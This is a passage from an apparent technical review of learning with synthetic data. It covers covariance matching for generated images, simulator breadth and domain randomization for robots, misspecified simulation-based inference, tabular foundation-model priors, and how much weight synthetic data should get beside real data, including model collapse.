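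Increasing all the synthetic variances by the same factor always lowers this risk, so finding the best covariance requires a limit on the total. Rezaei and colleagues fixed the trace of Σ_syn Σ_real⁻¹, which is the sum of the variance ratios, at p. They proved that the risk is then lowest when every ratio is 1, which makes the synthetic covariance equal to the real one. Their proof shows that moving part of a high ratio to a low one always lowers the risk. With 1,000 examples of each kind, ratios of 1.96 and 0.04 give an excess risk of 0.0013σ², compared with 0.001σ² when both ratios are 1.

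The result depends on which total is fixed. Suppose the real variances are 1 and 0.04, and the synthetic variances can sum to at most 1.04. Matching the real covariance again gives 0.001σ², but synthetic variances of 0.73 and 0.31 give 0.0007σ². A little extra variance helps a lot in a direction where real inputs hardly vary. The theorem therefore supports matching as a sensible target under one particular constraint, but doesn't rule out that some mismatched data would be better.

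In simulations with 600 features, 1,200 real examples and 1,200 synthetic ones, Rezaei and colleagues found that changing the angle between the means had no effect on the risk. The risk fell when they brought the synthetic covariance closer to the real one, and also when they scaled up the synthetic covariance.

### More features than examples

If p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit every training example exactly. Rezaei and colleagues analysed the set with the smallest Euclidean norm, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. The means again have no effect in the limit, but the proof also assumes that the true coefficients point in a random direction independent of the data and that the two covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors. This second condition means that real and synthetic inputs vary along the same axes and differ only in how much they vary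 along each one.

With fewer examples (n) than features (p), matching the synthetic covariance to the real one is proved optimal only when the real covariance is I and the total synthetic variance is fixed. The excess risk then includes an extra part, about (p − n)/p times the squared length of the true coefficient vector, because n examples cannot determine p coefficients. With 512 features and 400 examples, this factor is 22%. The extra part is the same for every synthetic covariance, so matching can reduce only the part of the risk that comes from noise.

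Outside this special case, a closer covariance can increase the error. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (2024) studied the same kind of fit to combined data with centred inputs and found that a larger difference between the input distributions sometimes lowers the error and sometimes raises it.

### Selecting generated images by their covariance

Rezaei and colleagues turned the theory into a method for choosing images from a large generated pool, one class at a time. CLIP first converts every image into 512 numbers, and a standard compression fitted to the real images reduces these to 32. Starting from an empty selection, the algorithm repeatedly adds the generated image that brings the selection's covariance matrix closest to that of the real images, measured by the sum of squared differences between their entries. It ignores the means. When the selection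 is large enough, a classifier is trained on the real and selected images together.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with 200 real images per class and 800 synthetic images selected from a pool of 10,000. Some pools came from text-to-image models. Others came from truncated GANs, whose output is less varied. A third type of pool contained 2,000 ordinary GAN images per class and 8,000 copies of two images, to imitate generators that have lost all variety.

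The researchers also used ImageNet-100, which contains photographs from 100 classes, and RxRx1, where the task was to identify which of four treatments the cells in a microscope image had received. The table gives accuracy on real test images. The researchers trained the networks from scratch, except for RxRx1, where they trained only the last layer of a pretrained network.

| Dataset and pool | Random selection | Best other method | Covariance matching | Real images instead |
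|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, truncated GANs | 49.4% | 52.8% (DS3) | 54.0% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, text-to-image | 51.3% | 54.2% (DS3) | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, mostly copies | 50.3% | 60.2% (K-means) | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| ImageNet-100, truncated GANs | 54.1% | 57.5% (DS3) | 57.5% | 62.7% |
| ImageNet-100, text-to-image | 49.8% | 54.0% (centre matching) | 53.1% | 62.7% |
| RxRx1, MorphGen | 87.3% | 89.7% (DS3) | 90.0% | not reported |

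DS3 divides the pool into clusters and samples from the clusters nearest to the real images. K-means makes as many clusters as there are images to select and takes one image from each. Centre matching takes the images closest to the average real image.

Covariance matching beat random selection in every row, but its lead over the best alternative was clear only for the truncated GANs on CIFAR-10. Even there, its lead was small compared with the variation between runs when networks were trained from scratch. The evidence is stronger for networks trained on a larger network's outputs, where covariance matching led DS3 59.8% to 58.3%, and for pretrained networks, where it led 69.2% to 68.2%. It also came first with two transformer architectures, although by less than 0.2 points when they were trained from scratch.

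With text-to-image images on CIFAR-10, the method matched the best alternative, but was slightly behind DS3 (59.2% to 59.4%) when learning from the larger network. On the corresponding ImageNet-100 pool, three other methods had higher averages, but chance could explain gaps of about that size. On the pool of copies, K-means was slightly ahead under all three ways of training. The RxRx1 result is too noisy to rank the leading methods, because each test set had only 80 images and the lead over DS3 amounts to about a quarter of an image.

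Covariance matching seems to work by choosing more varied images rather than more realistic ones. On the truncated GAN pool, its selection scored 0.50 on recall, which measures how much of the real variety a set covers, while random selection scored 0.44. Their scores on precision, which measures how realistic the individual images are, were almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. In another test, the researchers mixed 1,000 real images with 4,000 from Stable Diffusion, and covariance matching picked out a larger share of the real ones than any other method.

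These results are weaker evidence for the theory itself. The theorem for more examples than features requires the real examples alone to outnumber the features, but the experiments had 200 real images per class and 512 CLIP features. Rezaei and colleagues also selected images by directly minimizing the theorem's risk formula. Overall, this gave no better accuracy than simple covariance matching, and on the truncated GAN pool accuracy was 0.6 to 1.8 points lower.

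The image experiments also didn't isolate the effect of the mean. Centre matching was hardly better than random selection on the truncated GAN pool for CIFAR-10, as one would expect if the mean were unimportant. But choosing images near the average also reduces variety, which could explain the result too. On the text-to-image pool for ImageNet-100, centre matching had the highest accuracy, perhaps because it excluded images that didn't fit their class.

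### Several classes and different coefficients

The theory treats each class separately, but a classifier has to tell classes apart, often by the differences between their means. If the mean of the synthetic cats is shifted towards that of the real dogs, a classifier may learn the wrong boundary, an error the one-class theory doesn't cover. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that analysing several classes together could lead to different conclusions, especially when some classes are very rare or very similar.

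The theory also assumes that real and synthetic labels follow the same coefficients, which excludes label mismatch. If the synthetic coefficients differ from the real ones by a vector δ, training on centred synthetic data alone leaves a floor of δᵀΣ_real δ on the excess risk. A difference of 0.1 in the coefficient of one feature with variance 1 gives a floor of 0.01. With σ² = 1, that is five times the excess risk left by 13,000 examples in the case with variances of 1 and 0.04. Matching the covariance would not reduce this floor. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) allows the coefficients and the noise to differ between the two sources. It studies two ways of combining the sources, one of which trains on all the synthetic examples first and then on the real ones.

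## Should a simulator imitate reality closely or vary widely?

A simulator's designer must choose how much its output should vary. A simulated kitchen can copy one real kitchen as closely as possible, or its lighting, furniture and camera position can change at random from one example to the next. A perfect copy would make the distributions of simulated and real inputs equal. Variation moves the simulated distribution away from any single real kitchen but makes it more likely to cover the kitchens where a robot will work.

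### What a network learns from a simulator

Training starts from a prior distribution over the simulator's parameters, such as the friction of a floor or the growth rate of a tumour. A program repeatedly draws parameters θ from the prior and uses them to simulate an observation x. A network then learns to predict θ, or another label the simulator supplies, from x. If the network outputs a distribution h(θ | x), the usual loss is −log h(θ | x).

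Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017), in *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*, showed that this training amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. Let Q(θ | x) be the simulator's posterior, the distribution of the parameters that follows from its prior and its physics once x is known. Adding and subtracting log Q(θ | x) in the loss gives

E_Q[−log h(θ | x)] = E_Q[KL(Q(θ | x) ‖ h(θ | x))] + constant

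The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra log loss from using h in place of Q(θ | x). It is zero only when the two agree, and the constant doesn't depend on the network. With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, h therefore becomes the simulator's posterior, even if the simulator's assumptions are false.

Suppose a simulator draws a temperature θ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then adds Gaussian sensor noise of variance 1 to produce a reading x. By Bayes' rule, the best prediction of θ is x/2, and a network trained on this simulator would ideally learn it. If the real sensor also reads one unit too high, the best prediction is (x − 1)/2. The network's prediction is then half a unit too high at every reading compared with the best prediction, which gives a mismatch floor of 0.25 in squared error.

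### Broad, narrow and off-target simulators

Le and colleagues saw a much larger failure with Captchas, the distorted words that websites use to block automated programs. They wrote generators for seven styles and trained a network on each. The networks for Wikipedia and Facebook read over 90% of generated Captchas but almost none of the 500 real ones collected from each site. Even changes that people can hardly see caused errors. Faint noise cut the Wikipedia network's success on generated images from 93.6% to 24.0%, and changing the letter spacing by one pixel cut it to 65.2%.

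Le and colleagues illustrated the problem with two-dimensional bell curves. The simulated parameters had variance 2 in each direction and the real ones variance 1, with the same noise added to both. When the two distributions had the same centre, the training data included plenty of examples like the real ones. When the real centre moved 5 and then 8 units away, the network's estimates of the simulator's own posterior worsened each time. They concluded that an overly broad simulator is preferable to one that is slightly but systematically off.

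Their illustration used only one broad simulator, so it didn't test a narrow one. The temperature example allows that test. The table gives the excess squared error when the real temperatures follow N(0, 1), the sensor has no offset, and the network has learned the simulator's posterior exactly.

| Variance of simulated temperatures | Excess error, correct mean | Excess error, mean wrong by 5 |
|---|---|---|
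| 0.5 | 0.06 | 11.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

A broad simulator adds little error when its mean is right and prevents a lot of error when its mean is wrong. With the correct mean, simulator variances of 0.5 and 2 give the same excess error, and the actual squared error is 0.56 in both cases. However, a network trained on the narrow simulator predicts a variance of 0.33, which is overconfident, while one trained on the broad simulator predicts 0.67.

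Le and colleagues added random elastic distortions to their Captcha generator, so its images varied more than real ones. Success on real Captchas rose to 81% for Wikipedia and 42% for Facebook. The distortions may also have made some images more realistic, so the improvement may not be due to the extra variation alone.

### The density ratio for a broad and a narrow simulator

The table above involves label mismatch, because changing the prior changes the best prediction for a given reading. Breadth also matters when only the inputs differ. If real inputs follow N(0, 1) and simulated inputs follow N(0, s²), the density ratio is

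r(x) = s · exp(−(x²/2)(1 − 1/s²))

For s = 2, this is 2 · exp(−3x²/8), which never exceeds 2, so by the bound for full coverage, the real risk is at most twice the synthetic risk. For s = 0.8, the exponent is positive and the ratio grows without limit. It is 10 at x = 3 and 72 at x = 4, so a predictor could be badly wrong about extreme inputs with little effect on its synthetic risk.

Such inputs are rare in reality too, so a slightly narrow simulator may do little harm. By the earlier measure of thin coverage, the average of r² under Q, it is even better than the wide simulator, at 1.21 compared with 1.51. But that average becomes infinite for much narrower simulators, while for a very wide one with s = 10 it is only 7.1.

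### What breadth costs

The drawbacks of wide variation compound when many inputs vary independently. With ten normally distributed inputs, each twice as spread out as in reality, the ratio r of real to simulated density reaches 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and r² averages 62 over the simulated examples. Most simulated examples then combine values that rarely occur together in reality.

Wide variation also uses up the capacity of a limited model. Suppose the true rule is y = x³ and the model is a straight line through zero. Trained on real inputs, the line has a slope of 3 and a squared error of 6. Training on simulated inputs with s = 0.8 gives a slope of 1.92 and a squared error of 7.2 on real inputs. With s = 2, the slope is 12 and the error on real inputs is 87, because the line has to fit extreme inputs where the curve is very steep. Adding the missing term would remove the problem, as it would for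 the line fitted to y = x² earlier.

Scientific simulators can waste nearly all of their runs. Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, cite a detailed model of a brain cell in which 99.98% of the simulations drawn from the prior had undefined features. They also derived a bound on the extra loss at a given real observation. The bound grows with the average distance between that observation and the simulated ones, so a very broad prior can make the network less accurate for the observation a scientist wants to analyse.

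### Randomizing the simulator for robots

Robotics researchers use the term "domain randomization" for varying a simulator widely on purpose. The simulator draws new settings at random during training, so that the real world may look to the robot like one more variation. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, tested this in more than 10,000 trials with real robot arms. They used 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as stacking bowls, to train a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The table gives the model's success rate on the real robot, averaged over the tasks.

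| Settings that varied in simulation | Real success |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Every row used the same number of demonstrations, so the benefits of wider variation outweighed its drawbacks even with little data. Varying the geometry helped more than varying the appearance. Jin and colleagues suggest that varied geometry forces the model to tie its movements more closely to its visual input. A model trained with only one table height can succeed in simulation by memorizing how far to reach down.

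More realistic rendering also raised real-world success, although the gains became small beyond a medium setting, and more realistic physics had a smaller effect. How the model learned mattered about as much as the data. In a separate comparison, trial-and-error practice in an unvaried simulator raised average real-world success from 5.6% to 33.4%, and adding randomization raised it to 42.8%.

Randomization cannot replace a correct model of the robot. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes a 2018 experiment in which randomizing the physics was not enough to transfer a walking policy to a four-legged robot. The researchers first had to improve the simulation of the robot's motors and then randomize only what remained uncertain. Randomization had already worked for vision, where a detector trained in 2017 only on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera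 positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

Theory also favours narrowing the range where data allow it. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) discusses a known upper bound on how much reward a robot loses when it trains on M equally likely simulators, one of which is correct. If the simulators are clearly distinguishable, the bound is of the order of M³ log(MH), where H is the number of steps in a task. Doubling the number of simulators multiplies the bound by at least eight, though the actual loss may grow much more slowly. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds of this kind also require a finite set of actions, while most robots choose from a continuous range.

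Fickinger and colleagues analysed an alternative that chooses the range from recorded movements of the real robot. It fits a bell curve over the simulator's parameters to make the recorded movements as likely as possible. They proved that, as the recordings accumulate, the curve converges on the true parameters and its width shrinks to zero. The proof requires that some setting of the simulator matches the real robot exactly and that the recordings can distinguish it from the others. On this view, a wide range is a response to uncertainty, and it should narrow as real data reduces that uncertainty.

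A high average success rate across random simulators doesn't guarantee safety. *SPiDR* (2025) points out that a robot can stay within a safety limit on average in simulation but exceed it in reality, by an amount that depends on the mismatch between simulated and real physics. To correct for this, it adds a margin for the mismatch to the simulated safety cost.

### When no setting of the simulator is right

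Scientists often want to know a model's parameters, such as the growth rate of a tumour. Simulation-based inference estimates them when data are easy to simulate but their probability under the model is too hard to compute. In neural posterior estimation, a network learns the posterior from simulated pairs of parameters and data. The simulator is misspecified if no value of its parameters reproduces the distribution of the real data.

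Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that when the simulator is wrong, exact Bayesian inference normally settles on the pseudo-true parameters, those that bring the simulator closest to the real distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence. A network may not find these, because a real observation can lie far from everything in its training data. In experiments from *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024), networks and a standard sampling method gave almost the same posterior when the simulator was right, but considerably different posteriors when it was wrong.

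Kelly, Frazier and colleagues measured how severe this problem can be. Their simulator produced only positive numbers, while 5% of the "real" data came from a different source with mostly negative values. The network received the mean, variance and minimum of 200 numbers and estimated one parameter, whose target value was 0.79. They tested two repairs. The first gives more weight in training to simulations that resemble the real observation. This leaves the posterior at that observation unchanged, because the weights depend only on the observation and not on the parameters. The second allows for errors in individual summaries, such as a negative minimum, which the simulator cannot produce. The table gives results over 100 datasets.

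| Method | 95% intervals that contained the target | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0% | 1.01 |
| Allowing for errors in the summaries | 30% | 5.29 |
| Concentrating on similar simulations | 17–19% | 0.40–0.46 |
| Both repairs | 85–98% | 0.07–0.09 |

Neither repair was enough alone, because the prior was too broad and the simulator was wrong. In a second test, on time series, the standard network's intervals for the noise level always contained the true value of 0.1, but only because they were so wide. Its typical error was 0.49, compared with at most 0.02 for the two repairs together. On real measurements of four tumours, one version of the combined method fitted the growth curves best in three cases and tied for best in the fourth. Nobody knows the true parameters for these tumours, so a good fit doesn't prove that the estimates were right.

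Another repair uses unlabeled real observations to train the network to represent simulated and real observations the same way. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, found that its effect depends on what is wrong with the simulator. Their networks had to recover handwritten digits from blurred images. When the real images had two black rows that the simulator didn't produce, the best versions of this repair reduced the error from 0.326 to about 0.17. When the digits came from a different collection, which made the prior wrong, every version increased the error, from 0.252 to between 0.312 and 0.393. Matching the representations removes evidence that the real digits are unusual.

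They also tested a network trained on simulated images with random noise added to make them vary more. On images with random black and white pixels, its error was 0.176, compared with 0.326 for the standard network. On images with extra blur, its error was slightly worse than the standard network's, at 0.186 compared with 0.169. The added variation helped most when it resembled the disturbance in the test images.

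A few labelled real observations can show how the simulator is wrong. In *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues (2025) ran the simulator with the known parameters of each labelled observation to produce pairs of real and simulated data that should match. They trained a network to represent the two members of each pair alike, while also aligning a larger set of unlabelled observations. In tests with 10 to 1,000 labelled observations from a wind tunnel, a light tunnel and a simulated pendulum, the method generally gave the true parameters more probability than an earlier method that also handled one observation at a time. Alignment without labels failed completely. With 200 labelled blood-pressure recordings from hospital patients, the new method estimated heart rate and cardiac output better than all the alternatives, though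 it was slightly overconfident. It had no clear advantage when the simulator was only mildly wrong.

These repairs need the parameters to mean the same thing in the simulator and in reality. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) states this assumption and treats the mismatch as a corruption of the observations. If the simulator leaves out an essential mechanism, there may be no correct parameter value to recover. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) concludes that no method fully solves this case.

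### Training on millions of simulated tables

TabPFN, a network that predicts one column of a table from the others, uses a much broader simulator. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), it was trained on about 130 million simulated datasets from randomly generated causal models, in which some variables influence others. Each training example is a whole dataset with one or more labels hidden. Given a real table, the network reads the labelled rows and predicts the missing labels without further training.

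*Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes newer models of this type, gives the prediction that such a network approximates:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Here φ is a process that could have generated the table, and x* is the row whose label y* is missing. The factor p(φ | D) gives more weight to processes that fit the labelled rows, so the real data narrow a broad prior when the predictor is used.

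A broad prior can require only a little more real data. Suppose only one in a thousand simulated datasets comes from the right process, and each real row is twice as likely under that process as under the others. After ten rows, the right process is about as probable as all the others together, and after twenty it is about a thousand times as probable. The broad prior therefore requires roughly ten extra rows. But if the prior leaves out the right process, more rows can only lead to the best of the wrong ones. The network must also have enough capacity to approximate the integral.

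Developers have made their priors more varied. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review, attributes this to the difficulty of covering all real tables with one generator, and names TabICLv2, TabPFN-2.5 and TabPFN-3 as examples. It is often unclear how much a better prior contributes. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) notes that the second version of TabPFN changed both the prior and the network's design at once, so its improvement can't be credited to the prior alone.

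Real tables can supply patterns that simulated ones lack. In *Real-TabPFN*, Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025) continued training the second version of TabPFN on 71 real tables and tested it on 29 others, after checking for overlap between the two sets. The model's average normalized AUC rose from 0.954 to 0.976. Normalization sets the best method on each dataset to 1 and the worst to 0, so the increase in raw AUC may be much smaller.

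Adding more real data did not always help. About 97,000 web tables of around 100 rows each made the model worse, while 658 larger tables from another collection improved it. Garg and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the tables' small size. Size may also explain part of the benefit of the 71 tables. The model had originally trained on at most 2,048 rows at a time, and the improvement grew as Garg and colleagues raised that limit to 20,000. Larger simulated tables might therefore have produced some of the same gain. Neither the first stage of simulated tables nor the second stage of real ones is essential. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites TabDPT, a model trained on real tables from the start, as evidence that this approach can also be competitive.

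## How much weight should synthetic data get beside real data?

People with a few real examples often train on them together with a much larger synthetic set, and they have to decide how much weight to give each source. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, solved this problem exactly for the simple task of estimating a mean.

Each real example is a list of d numbers that vary around an unknown mean θ, each with variance 1. The synthetic examples vary in the same way around a different mean. With squared distance as the loss, the excess risk of an estimate is its squared distance from θ. Let G be the squared distance between the two means.

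Plain pooling takes the average of all n real and m synthetic examples. In expectation, this average lies a fraction m/(n + m) of the way from the real mean to the synthetic one, so the squared bias is that fraction squared times G. Random variation adds 1/(n + m) for each of the d numbers:

excess risk of pooling = (m/(n + m))² · G + d/(n + m)

As m grows, the second term goes to zero but the first approaches G, so the real data end up having no effect.

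Weighted ERM separates the weight of the synthetic data from their number. It minimizes (1 − w) times the average loss on the real examples plus w times the average loss on the synthetic ones. In this task, the result is (1 − w) times the real average plus w times the synthetic average, which gives

excess risk of weighted ERM = w²G + w²d/m + (1 − w)²d/n

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

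w* = (d/n) / (G + d/m + d/n)

The excess risk is then (1 − w*) · d/n. The table shows the results of these formulas for d = 10, n = 100, m = 900 and G = 0.4.

| Method | w | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Synthetic data only | 1 | 0.400 | 0.011 | 0.411 |
| Pooling | 0.90 | 0.324 | 0.010 | 0.334 |
| Best weight | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.065 | 0.080 |

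Pooling the real and synthetic data more than triples the error obtained from the real data alone, while weighting the synthetic data optimally reduces that error by a fifth. About 24 more real examples would achieve the same reduction as the 900 synthetic ones. Unlimited synthetic data would be equivalent to d/G = 25 more real examples.

Pooling can also help if the synthetic set is small enough. In this example, 14 synthetic examples would reduce the excess risk to 0.094, but more than 33 would raise it above 0.100. The error of pooling therefore falls and then rises as synthetic examples are added. With the best weight, extra synthetic examples never increase the expected error.

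### Stein's paradox and the choice of weight

The formula for the best weight gives an improvement however large G is, so even synthetic data unrelated to the real data should help a little. Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox. When the average of the data is used to estimate a mean in three or more dimensions, moving it a carefully chosen distance towards any fixed point lowers the expected squared error. This helps because random errors tend to put the average too far from that point. Weighted ERM makes a similar move by shifting the real average towards the synthetic one.

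In the example, synthetic data improve the estimate only if their weight is below 0.39, and a larger weight makes it worse. The best weight depends on G, which measures the synthetic data's distance from the real mean and so cannot be estimated from synthetic data alone. The James–Stein rule estimates the weight from the distance between the real and synthetic averages. With unlimited synthetic data, this gives an excess risk of about 0.086 in the example, compared with 0.080 for the ideal weight. In one or two dimensions, any such rule that beats the real average for some values of G does worse for others.

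For more complicated models, Jain and colleagues recommend trying a grid of values for the weight w and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out real data. They proved that for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, this comes close to the lowest achievable risk when the numbers of examples and features are both large. But the held-out set has to be large enough to tell similar weights apart. In their experiment with film reviews, it contained 10,000 real reviews, which someone short of real data would not have.

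### A scaling law for mixtures

Trying every combination of n, m and w is expensive, so Jain and colleagues proposed a formula that predicts the error of a mixture from separate experiments on each source. Let E_real(n) be the excess risk after training on n real examples alone, and E_syn(m) the excess risk, still on real data, after training on m synthetic examples alone. With unlimited synthetic data, the latter settles at E_syn(∞). The prediction is

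excess risk ≈ w² E_syn(∞) + [w² (E_syn(m) − E_syn(∞))^(1/β) + (1 − w)² E_real(n)^(1/β)]^β

With more real data, the error falls as n^(−β). With w = 0 or w = 1, the formula gives the error of the corresponding source alone. In the mean example, β is 1 and the formula is exact. Suppose instead that β is 0.5, real data alone give an excess risk of 0.10, and synthetic data alone give 0.15, which would fall only to 0.12 with unlimited synthetic data. Equal weights should then give about 0.082, lower than either source alone.

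Jain and colleagues derived the same form, as upper bounds or as an approximation for large samples, in several statistical models, including smooth function estimation and ridge regression. They then tested the law on these pairs of real datasets, where the second dataset played the role of synthetic data:

- IMDB film reviews, with reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or book reviews from Goodreads
- CIFAR-10 photographs, with CIFAR-100, which has different images and different classes
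- gene activity in 3,580 women with cancer, with data from 3,640 men

The results are averages of ten runs for each combination of n, m and w. The law predicted the effect of the weight well in most cases, but it is an approximation because it assumes the same exponent for both sources, and the measured exponents often differed somewhat. These tests do not show how well the law works for the output of a generator, whose errors may be more systematic than the differences between two real collections.

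In a ridge regression simulation with 500 features and 1,000 real examples, even surrogate data with unrelated coefficients lowered the error. This confirms the theory, but it isn't a strong reason to add unrelated data, because a stronger ridge penalty would probably have helped more. The penalty was only 0.001, and increasing it pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero. The true coefficients were closer to zero (a squared distance of 1) than to the surrogate coefficients (a squared distance of 2).

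### Synthetic data as a regularizer

Shidani and colleagues, whose work appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026, developed this view of synthetic data as a regularizer, something that pulls a predictor towards a default. In kernel ridge regression, the default is the generator's labelling rule g. The method chooses the function f that minimizes

(1 − w) · (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + w‖f − g‖²

The sum covers only the real examples. The second term replaces the average loss on synthetic examples with a distance between f and g. This amounts to assuming unlimited synthetic samples, so the theory ignores random variation in the synthetic data.

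Let λ = w/(1 − w), which corresponds to the number of synthetic examples per real one. Their bound on the excess risk is of the order of

(D + σ²)/(nλ²) + D · λ^(2 − 1/(4r))

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, D measures the difference between g and the true labelling rule, and r describes how smooth the functions are. The first term falls as λ grows and the second rises, so the bound is U-shaped. Minimizing it gives a best λ that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4) for smooth functions. With 16 times as much real data, the best ratio halves, so the best number of synthetic examples grows only eightfold. (The exponent in their corollary differs slightly from the one that follows from the bound, but this hardly changes the rate.)

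The step from λ to a number of synthetic examples is less rigorous, so the formula for the best number is better understood as a heuristic. The step treats two measures of distance between functions as interchangeable, which requires the kernel's eigenvalues to stay above some positive minimum, but the theorem assumes that they shrink to zero.

Their second bound covers general Lipschitz predictors and uses W₂, a version of the Wasserstein distance that squares distances before averaging them and then takes the square root. Leaving out constants, the excess risk is at most

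w · W₂² + (1 − w) · [R/w + W₂² + (1 − w)/(wn)]^(1/(k + 1))

where R is the lowest real risk in the model class and k is the effective dimension of the data. The first term is the cost of mismatch. The second comes from stability, since a predictor with a larger synthetic weight depends less on any single real example. If W₂ is zero, the best weight is 1. The bound falls very slowly with more real data. For k = 10, even a thousandfold increase in n reduces the second term by less than half.

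Both bounds become infinite as w goes to zero because synthetic data is their only source of regularization. This makes some synthetic data look better than none, but it doesn't show that a mixture beats real data with an ordinary penalty. The mean example gives a stronger reason to expect a U-shaped curve. Its error from bias grows as w², so a weight of 0.1 adds only a hundredth of the error that mismatch causes at a weight of 1. The classical bounds add mismatch in proportion to w, which explains the all-or-nothing recommendation described earlier.

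### Finding the best ratio in experiments

Shidani and colleagues tested their theory on the task of outlining damaged areas in brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. The real training set had 100 scans, or about 4,500 image slices, and they added between 0.25 and 8 synthetic slices per real one. As the share of synthetic slices grew, the validation loss fell until there were about two per real slice, then rose. When they made the synthetic images noisier, the curve became steeper and the best ratio of synthetic to real slices became smaller. Adding real scans, however, reduced the loss every time.

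The CIFAR-10 experiment started with 500 real images. With a good generator, accuracy kept rising as the number of synthetic images grew, so the second half of the U, where error rises, did not appear. With worse generators, the gains levelled off or turned into losses. In both experiments, the generator had learned from many real images that the classifier never saw, so part of the benefit came indirectly from extra real data.

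A formula for the best ratio would save a lot of computation, since training models at all the ratios in the brain scan experiment took about 222 GPU-hours. But the prediction depends heavily on how one measures the noise. Shidani and colleagues predicted a best ratio of 1.96 using the original pixel values, close to the observed value of 2, and 0.12 after rescaling the images to unit variance. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest a rule of thumb of at most two synthetic examples per real one.

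*The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) compared thirty ratios of synthetic to real images for training a network that counts canola branches. Real images alone gave an average error of 1.069 branches. Among the ratios compared, seven synthetic images per real one gave the lowest error, 0.988, and the error hardly changed up to a ratio of 18. Beyond about 22, it was higher than with real images alone. Improving the synthetic data helped more than adjusting the ratio. With 18,000 synthetic images whose branch counts followed nearly the same distribution as the real ones, the error was 0.927.

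### Can 1% of synthetic data stop progress?

Developers of large models often have plenty of data but cannot tell which examples are synthetic. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Strong Model Collapse* that in this situation, a model's error on real data can stop falling as the training set grows, even if the synthetic share stays as small as 1%. They call this strong model collapse.

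The paper's main model is linear regression. Real and synthetic inputs have the same distribution, but their labels follow different coefficients. The average squared difference between the two labelling rules is c². Pooling weights each source by its share of the examples. With unlimited data, least squares then finds coefficients a fraction w of the way from the real to the synthetic ones, where w is the synthetic share. The excess risk is therefore w²c², just as the squared bias in the mean example is w²G.

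For a finite dataset with N examples in total, d uncorrelated features with equal variance, and label noise of variance σ² in both sources, the excess risk is about

σ² · d/(N − d) + w²c² + w(1 − w)c² · d/(N − d)

The first term is the usual sampling error. The last term arises because disagreement between the two sources acts like extra label noise. Only the middle term remains as N grows, so it sets a floor on the error. The table shows when this floor starts to matter with 100 features, σ² = 1 and c² = 1.

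| Synthetic share | Floor | Examples at which the sampling error equals the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | about 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | about 10,000 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 500 |

The claim about 1% is therefore correct for this model, but the error stops falling only once it is already very low. With a million examples, 1% synthetic data would double the excess risk from 0.0001 to 0.0002, but with 10,000 examples it would make almost no difference.

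The floor also depends on c² staying constant. If a least-squares model trained on other real examples supplies the synthetic labels, c² is that model's own sampling error. A model trained on 10,100 examples with 100 features would have a c² of 0.01, so a synthetic share of 1% would give a floor of one millionth. When people repeatedly retrain models on model output, the errors from each model can add up to a larger c².

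### Does weighting prevent the collapse?

Dohmatob and colleagues argue that weighted ERM does not solve the problem, because the best weight for synthetic data approaches zero as the dataset grows. Their published formula for this weight approaches 1, which contradicts their text, but the conclusion is right. Jain and colleagues' formula for the mean example gives the same result. With 10,000 real examples instead of 100, and unlimited synthetic data, the best weight is 0.0025 and the excess risk falls by only 0.25%.

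The mathematics in the two papers is thus consistent, but they address different questions. Jain and colleagues find that synthetic data, given the right weight, can improve on a limited real dataset. Dohmatob and colleagues study what happens as training sets grow, and in their model synthetic data cannot replace real data. Weighting also requires knowing which examples are synthetic.

Another option is to train on the synthetic data first. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* analysed stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients after each example. If real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, the error has a floor proportional to w² times the label mismatch. Putting all the synthetic examples first removes this floor, because the real examples that follow gradually erase the influence of the synthetic ones. The synthetic data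 then provide only a starting point, which helps if it is close enough to the real coefficients.

### Larger models

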